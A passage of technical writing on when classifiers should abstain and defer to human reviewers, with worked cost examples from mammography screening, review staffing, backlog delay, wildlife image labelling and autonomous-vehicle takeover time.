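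A hospital can also run a model on new patients without letting it affect their care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of this kind, which ran Google's mammography model on 9,266 cases at 12 sites. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the model's threshold needed recalibrating. A cut-off on an abstention score could need the same correction.

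Regulation affects how much work a hospital can save. The German system is a certified medical device, and its maker has to monitor it after release. As long as two people must read each mammogram, a confident answer can shorten a reading but can't replace it. Dvijotham and colleagues note that some countries require a radiologist to be present when a chest X-ray is taken. An added abstention layer changes which of the diagnostic model's answers reach the clinician, so the combined system needs its own evidence even if the model is locked.

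None of these live studies tested a learned second stage. The German system used fixed thresholds, and the evidence for CoDoC comes from old records. The missing test would randomise patients between a tuned confidence threshold and a learned abstention score, with both applied to the same frozen model at the same coverage. Clinicians would handle the withheld cases under their normal workload, and researchers would follow up both the answered and withheld cases.

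Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the threshold misses 13 cancers per 100,000 accepted mammograms, as in the German data, and the learned score misses half as many. The trial would need about 360,000 accepted mammograms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both methods on every image and following up the cases where they disagree would need fewer mammograms, but wouldn't show how clinicians respond to each method.

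### Staffing the fallback

Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day at 80% coverage, so people read the other 2,000. At three minutes each, this takes 100 hours, or 17 people reading for about six hours each. If an hour of reading costs 40 euros, each case costs 2 euros to read. If an error costs 40 euros, the fee β is 2/40 = 0.05.

The people are wrong on 4% of all cases, so the manager sets c = 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. But they are wrong on 15% of the difficult cases that the classifier withholds, so c should be 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 for those cases. Suppose the classifier's conditional error is 0.12 on 1,200 of the 2,000 cases and 0.40 on the other 800.

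| Abstention cost used | Cases sent to people | Errors among the 2,000 | Reading time | Total loss, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2,000 | 300 | 100 hours | 400 |
| 0.20 | 800 | 264 | 40 hours | 304 |
| Never abstain | 0 | 464 | none | 464 |

Correcting c raises coverage to 92%, saves 60 hours of reading a day and prevents 36 errors. Although the 1,200 cases look hard for the classifier, people make more errors on them than it does.

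When staff can't read every case worth deferring, the service should send them the cases where e(x) − q(x), the classifier's error probability minus theirs, is highest. Staff should read a case with e = 0.30 and q = 0.05 before one with e = 0.60 and q = 0.55, even though the classifier is more likely to be wrong on the second. If reading times differ, the service should rank cases by the gain after the fee, divided by the minutes each case takes.

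Delay raises c further. If the service sends 2,000 cases a day to staff who can read 1,500, the backlog reaches 5,000 after ten days and a new case waits more than three days. If each day of waiting adds 0.02 to c, it rises from 0.20 to about 0.27. It keeps rising until the service sends no more cases each day than the staff can read.

Wu and colleagues also consider a fallback that is sometimes unavailable. Suppose it is available with probability a. If it isn't, the system loses w in wasted time and then gives the classifier's answer after all. Comparing the two expected losses shows that deferring is worthwhile when

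e(x) > β + q(x) + w · (1 − a)/a

With w = 0.04, the last term is 0.01 if the fallback is available 80% of the time and 0.16 if it is available 20% of the time.

Coverage also tends to overstate the time saved, because the cases a classifier can answer are often quick for people too. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Examinations tagged as normal made up 59% of the AI-supported group but only about 46% of its reading time.

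Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring only 1,000 of 109,000 wildlife images a month to people would reduce the work from 302 hours to 3. They get 302 hours by assuming that every image takes ten seconds, but they also estimate that an easy image takes only one. At that rate, people would need about 33 hours to review all the images, so deferral would save about 30 hours instead of 299.

### When the fallback is too slow

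A radiologist can review a withheld mammogram the next day, but a driver may have only seconds to take over from an autopilot. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, and the classifier can't identify an object 90 metres ahead. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, the car will have travelled 150 metres by then. If the object is a real obstacle, q(x) is close to 1 however good the driver is, and deferring to the driver achieves nothing.

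The system needs a fallback that works without the driver, such as braking. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car stops in 75 metres. Braking for a plastic bag could cause a rear-end collision, so the abstention score has to account for both that risk and the chance of hitting something. If the object were 300 metres away, the driver would have ten seconds and could be the better fallback. The right value of c therefore depends on the time left as well as on the image.

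The second stage also takes some of that time. Stopping within 90 metres leaves 15 metres, so running the classifier and computing the abstention score can take at most half a second in total.
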